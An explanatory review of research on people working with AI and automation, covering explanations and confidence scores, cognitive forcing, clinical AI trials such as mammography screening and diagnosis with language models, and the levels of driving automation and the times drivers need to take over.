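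On beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI alone got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence score got 89%, better than either alone. When the AI also highlighted the words that most influenced its answer, they got 88%. The researchers found no significant benefit from explanations on book reviews or on logic questions from law-school admission tests either, even when a person had written the explanations. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the explanations persuaded people to agree with the AI without helping them judge whether it was right.

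For example, a negative beer review may praise the beer's colour before complaining about the taste. If the AI wrongly labels the review positive, it can highlight the praise as evidence. To find the error, the user has to read the rest of the review, as she would have had to do without the AI.

In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the explanations did reveal errors. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was the AI's route drawn on the maze, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In an experiment with 340 people, the drawn route made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, it made people less likely to accept wrong answers, and in an exploratory analysis they also solved more mazes correctly. Checking a route for wall crossings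 takes far less effort than solving a large maze, but barely less than solving a small one.

The format also mattered. Another 170 people got the route in words ("left, up, right" and so on) and had to trace it themselves. They accepted wrong answers more often than people who saw it drawn.

The two studies are consistent if explanations help mainly by making answers quicker to check. The benefit official's ten-minute check wasn't worthwhile because it saved only 4.8 minutes on average. If every figure in the draft letter linked to its source page in the file, the check might take three minutes and would then be worthwhile. But he can't tell from the links that the letter leaves out the claimant's second job. If the quicker check catches only half the errors instead of 80%, it saves three minutes on average, which is only as long as it takes.

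Explanations also work unusually well in mazes, because a wrong route always contains a visible mistake. A language model can give a plausible argument for a wrong answer, with no mistake that is as easy to see. The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues found a benefit as well as over-reliance. When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw its reasoning and verdict judged 86% of the sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When its verdict was wrong, they did worse than people without help, even though the screen warned that the summary might mislead them.

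People who saw only the search results and quotations got 79.3% right when the AI's hidden verdict was right. When it was wrong, they got 64.0% right, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing quotations therefore helped less than showing a correct verdict, but avoided the harm of showing a wrong one. The researchers also tried showing two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". This removed the over-reliance but also the benefit, and participants may have ignored both arguments.

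### Confidence scores

A confidence score takes less time to read than an explanation, and in the beer-review study it was enough to produce synergy. In the sample of comments that the researchers analysed, 90 people mentioned using the score. About a quarter of them described a cut-off, usually between 80% and 100%, below which they tended to distrust the AI.

Such a rule depends on how closely the score matches the program's actual accuracy. Suppose a radiologist is right 80% of the time and follows the program whenever it shows at least 85%. If the program's "90%" answers are right only 70% of the time, she gets 70 of every 100 such cases right instead of the 80 she would get alone. She also loses accuracy if the program is underconfident. If it shows 70% for answers that are right 90% of the time, she decides these cases herself and gets 80 of every 100 right instead of 90.

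The AI's raw scores in the beer-review experiment were poorly calibrated, as is common with neural networks, so the researchers corrected them using separate reviews before showing them to anyone (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*). A hospital can correct its AI's scores the same way if it has enough of its own cases with known outcomes, and it may have to repeat the correction after the AI is updated or when its patients change.

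A language model may not come with a usable confidence score. Jain and colleagues produced one by running their fact-checking AI 50 times on each sentence and counting how often the answers agreed. The scores were fairly well calibrated, but each required 50 runs. A score that is informative on one kind of question may also be uninformative on another, as GPT-5-mini's results on the deception questions showed.

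People over-relied on the fact-checking AI's verdicts even when its confidence score was low and fairly well calibrated. A user can't do much with a score of 60% unless she knows how often she would be right herself. She should trust her judgment if her own accuracy on such sentences is 70%, and follow the AI if it is 50%.

### Making people think first

Designers can also interrupt users so that they have to think before accepting an answer. Psychologists call these interruptions "cognitive forcing functions", and doctors and pilots use versions such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three kinds. One made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. Participants had to look at a picture of a meal, find the ingredient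 with the most carbohydrates and pick a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

The table shows how often the 199 people in the analysis identified the right ingredient.

| | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI had missed the right ingredient, explanations almost eliminated people's ability to find it. Forcing recovered a little under half of that loss, but overall accuracy was practically the same as with explanations. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that accuracy on the other meals fell from roughly 72% with explanations to 67% with forcing. People who resisted more bad suggestions seem to have rejected some good ones too.

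The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. Answering first may help where people follow the AI too readily, but backfire where they already tend to ignore it, as the doctors in the knee study did.

Forcing also tends to be unpopular. Participants tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that chooses its software by staff preference may pick the version that leads to more errors. A department would also have to allow for the time, since 30 seconds on each of 100 images adds up to 50 minutes.

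Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing questions, which people had to answer before they could review a language model's draft. The 214 participants used the model for writing tasks, and it produced a plan of the steps it would take along with a draft. One group had to identify hidden assumptions in the plan, a second had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third did both. The rest got no questions.

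The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, and it did not increase mental effort. Asking both questions seemed no better and possibly worse. Users thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so their preference was again a poor guide to what worked. This may be because looking for assumptions makes users consider what the model got wrong about the request, while imagining a different step takes the rest of the plan for granted. The study supports asking one well-chosen question, but it concerned writing, where users can often see whether a draft meets their needs, and a doctor can't see in the same way whether a diagnosis is right.

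### Teaching people where the AI fails

Developers can tell users about the error boundary instead of leaving them to discover it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes short statements of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases, which its developers would collect during testing. For the mammogram program, one might be "right on 75% of images of dense tissue". The radiologist would know on her first day what might otherwise take her years to notice, and the supplier could revise the statement after each update.

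Most of the work falls to the developers, who have to guess which groups are worth testing and find enough cases in each. A figure of 75% from 100 images has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The results with Marvin also suggest keeping the list short, since people found even two rules harder to use than one.

This kind of teaching differs from a general course on AI. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken such a course, and those who received flawed advice still did worse than the others. They could learn from the course that the model makes mistakes, but not which kinds of patient to worry about, because the errors followed no pattern they could have learned in advance.

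Language models make it harder to write a useful list of weak points. Researchers describe the models' abilities as a "jagged frontier" because a model may fail at something people find easy, such as counting the letters in a word, and succeed at something they find hard. A user who judges a model as she would a colleague will therefore often be wrong. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to such failures. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

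The average bid was 27 cents among participants who saw the tool make one error, 24 among those who saw three, and 21 among those who saw five. If winning depended only on the tool's success rate, the chance they were bidding on would have been worth about 45 cents after one error and 25 after five, so bids fell by 6 cents while the value fell by about 20. Participants had to write their own descriptions, and some may have doubted their skill at this, but ten examples seem to have given them only a rough idea of how good the tool was.

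Contrary to what the researchers expected, people bid about the same whether the tool had failed on simple diagrams (23 cents) or complex ones (25 cents). Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an odd pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. A calculator is very unlike a person, for example, but people understand what it can do. In the experiment, the errors all fell at one end of a scale of difficulty, and the diagrams came in order. A model's errors in a hospital would follow a much less regular pattern, so the experiment is weak evidence that users can cope with a jagged frontier in practice.

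### From a general limit to the case at hand

Even a user who knows an AI's weak points perfectly can't tell from that knowledge alone whether it is wrong this time. Ferrario and colleagues similarly argue that because synergy summarises past cases whose answers are known, a user can't use it to decide whether to rely on the AI in the current case.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where its confidence was highest and 18 of the 25 where it was lowest. This is useful for a user to know, because seven of the eight errors are in the low-confidence group, but the score doesn't distinguish those seven from the 18 correct answers. If she ignores the AI on all 25, she gains only if she gets more than 18 right herself. At 82%, which was people's overall accuracy on the beer reviews, she would get 20 or 21. If she accepts the AI's answers on the other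 25, she gets 24 more, for a total of about 89% of the 50 reviews. People who saw confidence scores achieved the same accuracy, so they may have gained about as much from the scores as they could.

General knowledge of an AI's limits changes a decision only when it changes who is more likely to be right, or whether a check is worth the time. Suppose a radiologist learns that the program is right on 75% of dense images. If she is right on 85% of them, she should trust her own reading of those images when the two disagree. If she is right on only 70%, she should still follow the program unless she has further evidence, and learning its accuracy only makes her less comfortable doing so.

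A hospital can therefore allocate tasks according to what it knows about the program's limits, for example by sending every dense image to a second radiologist, instead of relying on a tired radiologist to remember a warning in the manual. If it does rely on a warning, the warning should appear when a dense image is on the screen. The radiologist also needs something to check in that particular case, such as last year's image beside this year's with the changed region outlined. This matters for laws that require meaningful human oversight, since an official may know every listed limitation and still be unable to see what is wrong with a particular file.

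None of this helps much with the one error among the 25 most confident answers. It has a high confidence score and belongs to no known weak group, and people who saw explanations had no easy way to find it either. To catch it reliably, someone would have to judge all 25 cases without looking at the AI's answers, be right where the AI was wrong, and be confident enough to overrule an AI that is right on the other 24.

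## How is the work divided in clinics, and with what results?

Clinics have mostly used AI either to sort cases or to advise doctors on every case. The evidence is stronger for sorting, which helped radiologists find more cancers with far less reading in a large randomised trial of breast screening. Advice on every case has brought smaller or less certain gains. With language models, the results seem to depend on how the doctor and the model exchange answers.

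### Sorting mammograms

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each woman's images, which is called double reading. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether an AI could pick out the images that need a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening.

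*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the workflow, in which a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The scale was designed to put about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, 7.2% of the total. For scores of 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious spots on the image. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start but were told to switch on the marks only at the end of their own reading. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

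The program therefore never cleared a woman by itself. It allocated the second radiologist's time, which is a cautious form of the case allocation that Rajpurkar and Topol recommend.

The table combines the results from Hernström and colleagues with the final results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers.

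| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
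| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings with the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports almost the same reduction, 44.3%, in the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. These figures measure readings, not hours, so the reduction in time would be smaller if radiologists took longer on each image when nobody else would read it.

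The radiologists had instructions to recall the women with the highest scores, roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. But they recalled only 38.9% of these women, which helped keep false alarms about as rare as under double reading.

Hernström and colleagues wanted the risk scores to influence the radiologists. Radiologists who know how common cancer is among the images they are reading can search harder when it is common and be slower to recall healthy women when it is rare. This fits Pesenti and colleagues' suggestion that people may do better if they know what mix of cases to expect. But the trial introduced the scores, the marks and the new reading rule together in the AI group, so it can't show how much each contributed.

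### What "non-inferior" means

The trial mainly tested whether halving the reading would lead to more missed cancers. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would count as non-inferior if they could rule out an interval cancer rate 20% or more above that of double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is just below 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior by this criterion.

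The same interval means that the true rate could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than with double reading. An 18% higher rate would mean about three extra interval cancers per 10,000 women. The result is good evidence that the new arrangement isn't much worse, but it doesn't show that the AI prevents interval cancers. A news report, ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast*, nonetheless attributed the 12% reduction to the AI. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly described the reduction as non-significant.

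The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs careful interpretation. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra 76 probably would not have become apparent within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them is overdiagnosis and leads to needless treatment.

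Overdiagnosis also raises sensitivity. If the double-reading group had found 65 more harmless cancers and nothing else had changed, its sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 77.9% without any benefit to the women.

The types of cancer suggest that much of the gain was real. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not yet grown into the surrounding tissue. The AI group had no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers than the control group. If the AI mostly brought diagnoses forward, radiologists should find fewer advanced cancers in that group at the next round. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three analyses had overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an endpoint.

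The results may also be hard to repeat elsewhere. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a Barcelona radiologist, noted in a comment for Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial used one country's health system, one AI, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Still, results from routine screening elsewhere are encouraging. According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, after Denmark's programme adopted AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens and the reading workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised, so the women or the radiologists may have differed in other ways.

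### Taking the doctor out of some cases

MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether radiologists working with the AI do better than the AI alone. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial that compared several ways of reading the same women's images, comes closer to answering this. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), while the AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). Both were non-inferior to two radiologists on this measure, but a screening service would also need to know how many healthy women each arrangement recalls.

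Some dermatologists have gone further and let an AI discharge patients. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports a study, led by Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London, of 8,391 patients with suspected skin cancer at two hospital sites. If the AI classified a lesion as benign, the patient could go home without a clinician reviewing the case. A dermatologist assessed the high-risk cases remotely. After exclusions, the AI discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other. The researchers estimated that the AI discharges and remote assessments together saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time compared with seeing everyone in person.

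Missed cancers were rare, and the researchers found no harm during follow-up. But no doctor looked at the lesions the AI discharged, so this is reassuring only if the follow-up was long enough for a missed melanoma to become apparent. The study was a conference presentation, partly funded by a L'Oréal-owned skincare brand, so it is much weaker evidence than MASAI.

### Advice on every lung scan

The hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham studied kept a radiologist on every case and showed her the AI's result. The data cover 117,063 scans of the lung arteries and 389 radiologists, and a little over half of the scans date from after the hospital system introduced the AI. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious region. Scans without a detected clot kept their place in the queue and got a grey indicator.

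This design is meant to combine advice with a form of sorting, but the sorting rarely happened. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after she had opened the scan, so the AI worked almost entirely as a second check.

Radiologists agreed with the AI on 84% of the scans it flagged and 97% of those it cleared. Goldsmith-Pinkham reads this as a sign that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but the gap could arise even if they ignored the AI. Suppose 10% of scans show a clot, the radiologist and the AI each find 88% of the clots and raise a false alarm on 2% of the other scans, and their errors are unrelated. They would then agree on 97% of the scans the AI clears but only 73% of those it flags, because most scans have no clot.

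Rejected alerts fell from 30% to 12% overall, but the trend varied among radiologists. Among those who disagreed most often with the AI's alerts, the rate fell from about 65% in the first year to 30% by year two, then rose to about 50% by year five. Goldsmith-Pinkham also measured how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's key image. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with the AI most, at 91%. Agreement was 81% both among those who rarely did so and among those who did so most often. Radiologists who rarely viewed the image may have been bypassing the AI, while those who viewed it most may have been checking it closely, but a hospital could not distinguish the two groups by their agreement rates.

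It isn't clear that patients gained. Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before the AI and 10.3% after, and death rates were roughly unchanged. The average time from ordering a scan to the diagnosis rose from 3.57 to 3.72 hours. The number of scans per radiologist each month nearly doubled, which might be a gain in productivity but might also reflect changes in who was reading and how many scans doctors ordered. The share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, so the patients before and after were not the same, and the study provides much stronger evidence about how radiologists behaved around the AI than about what the AI achieved.

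### Language models and written cases

In the 2024 trial that shaped early views of language models in diagnosis, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases based on real patients, and half of the doctors could use ChatGPT Plus, which ran GPT-4. HealthDay's *Can AI Boost Accuracy of Doctors' Diagnoses?* (2024) reports that doctors scored about 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored more than 92%. These are average marks on a scheme that gave credit for reasoning and proposed next steps as well as for the diagnosis, although HealthDay describes them as rates of correct diagnosis.

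In the terms used for other teams, the doctors showed no clear augmentation and were far from synergy. However, the model working alone received a complete, tidy case that someone had already compiled from the history, examination and tests. A doctor in a clinic has to gather that information first.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because later models are stronger and doctors have had more practice with them. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* describes a more recent comparison, using the records of 76 emergency patients in Boston. OpenAI's o1, which is also no longer new, got the diagnosis right in 67% of cases from the first information available, compared with 50–55% for doctors. With more detail, the gap narrowed, with o1 right in 82% of cases and doctors in 70–79%. The study tested the model and doctors separately,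 so it doesn't show how doctors would have done with the model's help.

AI may save doctors time even when it doesn't improve their accuracy. In Goh's trial, doctors with ChatGPT took 8.6 minutes per case, compared with 9.4 for those without it. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a newer clinical trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but didn't change their accuracy. Whether such software is worth paying for depends on how much time it saves and what doctors do with that time.

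### Who should answer first?

A follow-up to Goh's trial used the same cases and marking scheme but changed how doctors worked with the model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) customised GPT-4 to give its own list of possible diagnoses, compare it with the doctor's, and comment on where the two agreed and disagreed. They randomly assigned 70 American doctors either to see the AI's opinion before answering, or to answer first using the usual references and then see the AI's opinion, with the chance to revise.

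| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with usual references | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors who used the AI, in either order, scored higher than those who used the usual references. The two orders did not differ significantly overall, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored about 9 percentage points higher. The AI alone had the highest average (90%, according to the study's abstract), but it did not differ significantly from the assisted doctors, and only 30 of its answers were marked.

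The improvement on Goh's trial could have causes other than the collaborative design, which Everett and colleagues credit for it. Only 8% of their doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Their doctors also had to paste in the full case, after a demonstration, so the model nearly always had all the information. The doctors who answered first had a second chance at each case. No group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so some of their improvement could have come from thinking about the case again.

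The transcripts showed that when the doctor went first, the model did not reliably analyse the case independently before considering her answer, although Everett and colleagues had instructed it to. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had received them, compared with 3% where the model went first. The model's second opinion therefore partly repeated the doctor's, which could lead to the kind of double counting that Agarwal and colleagues suspected among radiologists.

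Software could prevent this by sending the model only the case and withholding the doctor's answer until the model has finished. The doctor would still form her own view first, but it would not influence the model's list. How she then responds to the AI's opinion is a harder problem. After seeing it, doctors in this group improved their score on the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. These results come from a preprint that used only written cases.

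### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult, which Penda Health uses in its primary care clinics in Kenya, checks a health worker's notes in the background, since she may not have time to consult a model about each patient when her waiting room is full. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) explains that a green signal means the AI found nothing wrong, yellow means it found a small problem, which she can click on to read about, and red means the notes suggest something critical.

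Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. The AI displayed a yellow box advising her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. In this example, the AI linked a number in the notes to a possible danger, but Njeri had to listen to the heart.

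A randomised trial covered nearly 10,000 patient visits at 16 clinics. Half of the clinical officers worked with AI Consult and half took notes on a computer without it. Six Kenyan family doctors graded the notes and judged that the officers with AI Consult made better diagnoses and treatment plans. The tool cost about 4 cents per patient.

Treatment failures in the trial, such as death or symptoms that did not clear up, were somewhat less common with the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, said such failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, roughly 14 times as many as this one had.

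The grades are also only indirect evidence about care, because the judges saw only the notes, and AI Consult flags gaps in the notes as well as problems in the care. If it prompted an officer to write down an examination she would have done anyway, her grade could rise while the patient's treatment stayed the same. Some improvement in care seems likely, given cases like Njeri's, but its size is uncertain.

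The tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result. The health charity PATH, where Mateen is chief AI officer, sponsored the trial, and the Gates Foundation paid for it.

### Who answers for the diagnosis?

Doctors may check an AI's advice differently depending on who will take the blame for a mistake. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested this with 96 Chinese doctors in four groups of 24. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could revise any diagnosis that differed from the AI's.

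One group read that the doctor was fully responsible, and another read that the doctor and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A third, the "dynamic" group, got reminders about responsibility when the doctor and the AI disagreed. The control group got no statement about responsibility. The doctors also rated their confidence, and Liu and Wu measured the gap between that confidence and the doctors' accuracy, so a lower number is better.

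| Responsibility | Diagnoses right | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.04 |
| Full | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 0.38 |

Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made almost no difference to their accuracy. This casts some doubt on the view that holding doctors liable is enough to make them check the AI's output. Sharing responsibility equally may have reduced accuracy, though the difference from the control group could have been chance (*p* = 0.07). The dynamic group was clearly more accurate than the control group.

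Equal and dynamic responsibility both led doctors to change their answers more often than the control group did, and by similar amounts. Since the groups started about equally accurate, the doctors in the dynamic group must have chosen better when to change, or what to change to. Liu and Wu suggest that a reminder at the moment of conflict encourages doctors to verify the advice, while equal sharing lets them feel less accountable. They did not measure how responsible the doctors felt, so this explanation is a guess. A prompt that only said "check this again" might have worked as well.

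The confidence figures are hard to interpret. According to the published definition, Liu and Wu compared confidence with whether each answer was right (1) or wrong (0). The dynamic group got 28% of its answers wrong, so an average gap of 0.04 would mean that these doctors averaged at most 14% confidence in their wrong answers, even if they were completely certain of their right ones. Doctors rarely know their own mistakes that well. The figures make more sense as a comparison of average confidence with average accuracy, but a doctor could score well on that measure while being just as sure of her wrong answers as of her right ones.

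The experiment was small and no patient could sue, so it provides little evidence about real liability. It does suggest that hospitals could try such a prompt as a cheap change. However, the prompt never appears when the doctor and the AI agree on the same wrong diagnosis, and Liu and Wu warn that doctors may stop noticing it after a while.

### What happens to the doctor's own skill?

The results so far compare doctors with and without AI at a given time. Working with AI might also change how well doctors perform without it, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

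Doctors find more adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies while AI software is highlighting possible growths. Sánchez describes two randomised trials of such software. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In a trial of 1,058 patients, the shares were 29.1% and 20.3%. Most of the additional adenomas in the first trial were small, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

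A 2025 study then compared examinations that doctors did without the AI before and after they began using it routinely. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This drop of about a fifth would be serious if it reflected a loss of skill. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so other changes over the same period could explain it. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Sánchez calls the finding a signal that needs testing and says it can't establish how large or lasting any loss of skill is.

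Even taken at face value, the drop alone would not justify giving up the AI. Suppose the software adds 9 percentage points when it is on, as in the less favourable trial, and the doctor loses 6 points when it is off. A clinic would still find more adenomas overall if it used the AI in more than 40% of its examinations. This assumes that the 9-point gain lasts. The gain could shrink if doctors search less carefully because they expect the software to highlight everything, and so start to miss the growths it overlooks.

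Clinics may sometimes have to work without the AI. In MASAI, the program failed to give a score for 0.7% of the examinations in its group, so radiologists had to read those without it. The trial's radiologists were supposed to search each image before switching on the AI's marks, which may help them keep their skill, since they still practise on every mammogram. But the trial did not test how well they read without the program afterwards. A hospital could check this by having its doctors work through some cases without the AI every few months and comparing the results with those from before it was introduced.

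## How is driving divided between the driver and the automation?

In most automated cars that people can buy, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and corrects its mistakes. People are bad at this kind of watching, and there is little evidence that the arrangement prevents crashes. In a few cars, the driver may look away until the car signals her to take over. Driverless taxis can request advice from remote staff. How driving is divided also affects who gets the blame after a crash.

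### Three questions about any car

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an industry standard that defines six levels of automation. Three questions are enough to tell the levels apart.

| Level | Who steers and brakes? | Who watches the road? | Who responds when the automation can't cope? |
|---|---|---|---|
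| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and car (the car either steers or controls speed) | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Car | Driver | Driver, whether or not the car gives a warning |
| 3 | Car | Car | Driver, when the car asks |
| 4 | Car, in certain places and conditions | Car | Car |
| 5 | Car, everywhere | Car | Car |

A level describes a feature while it is switched on, so the same car may be at level 2 on the motorway and level 0 in town. Automatic emergency braking doesn't raise the level, because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged.

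PAVE (2026), an American education campaign, summarises the rules for drivers in a handout. At level 2 you are driving even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering. At level 3 you are not driving, even though you are in the driver's seat, but you must drive when the feature requests it.

People have the hardest work at levels 2 and 3. A level 2 driver does the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge warned about, and may have only a second or two to notice and correct the car's mistakes. A level 3 driver can read her messages, but must be able to resume driving quickly, whatever she is doing.

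*Levels of Automation*, by the carmakers' association Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives the example of a level 3 feature that drives in slow, dense motorway traffic and hands control back to the driver when the traffic clears. Mercedes-Benz began selling a system of this kind in Germany in 2022. Even a level 3 feature may not issue a request for the driver to take over in rare cases such as a mechanical failure, according to the association.

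### Taking over, step by step

Suppose a driver is reading on her phone in a level 3 car when the car reaches a stretch without lane markings and sounds a chime. She has to notice the chime, look up, understand what the traffic around her is doing, and choose whether to brake or steer. She also has to put the phone down and get her hands and feet into position before she can act.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from the request, or from the event that called for a takeover, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour covers about 91 metres.

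Many of the studies compared two conditions, and the differences show what slows people down.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time, in seconds |
|---|---|
| Holding a device | +1.33 |
| Doing a visual task with hands free, compared with no task | +0.29 |
| Having eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 |
| Having other traffic around | +0.49 |
| Getting a request, compared with none | −0.58 |
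| Getting a request by sound, compared with a visual request only | −1.41 |
| Taking over for the second time, compared with the first | −1.00 |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound each come from five or fewer studies. Still, the difference between a handheld phone and a dashboard screen is large. At motorway speed, a car travels about 44 metres in the extra 1.33 seconds, which is a good reason to let level 3 drivers watch a film on the car's own screen but not on a tablet.

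Three seconds' warning may not be enough, even though drivers took over in 2.72 seconds on average. The average can hide drivers who took much longer, and Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that these are the people who crash. They add that the meta-analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well. A driver can grab the wheel before understanding the scene. Earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise concluded that a fully distracted driver needs more than seven seconds to take over successfully, and that ten seems adequate.

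Long takeover times can be just as misleading. The slowest group average, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they probably took longer because they had time. In the most urgent situations, the average was 2.25 seconds.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, where nobody can get hurt and participants may well expect something to happen. Findings on some effects also conflict. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, estimates that alerts shorten takeover time by 65%, much more than Zhang and colleagues found. It also associates heavier traffic with faster takeovers, while Zhang and colleagues found slower ones.

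### Watching a car that rarely needs help

At level 2 the driver is supposed to be watching already, so in principle she can skip the first steps of a takeover, but she may not be watching. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study whether drivers pay attention in ordinary driving. Its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports two month-long studies.

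In one study, 29 people spent a month driving a Volvo whose Pilot Assist system steers and keeps its distance from other cars. They ate, groomed themselves or used their phones more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. Two of the three groups of drivers became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, which had the latest software, was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

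The other study followed 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention by detecting slight turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a reminder, then gave louder warnings, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to nudge the wheel before the warnings escalated. They also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the reminders than they had at first.

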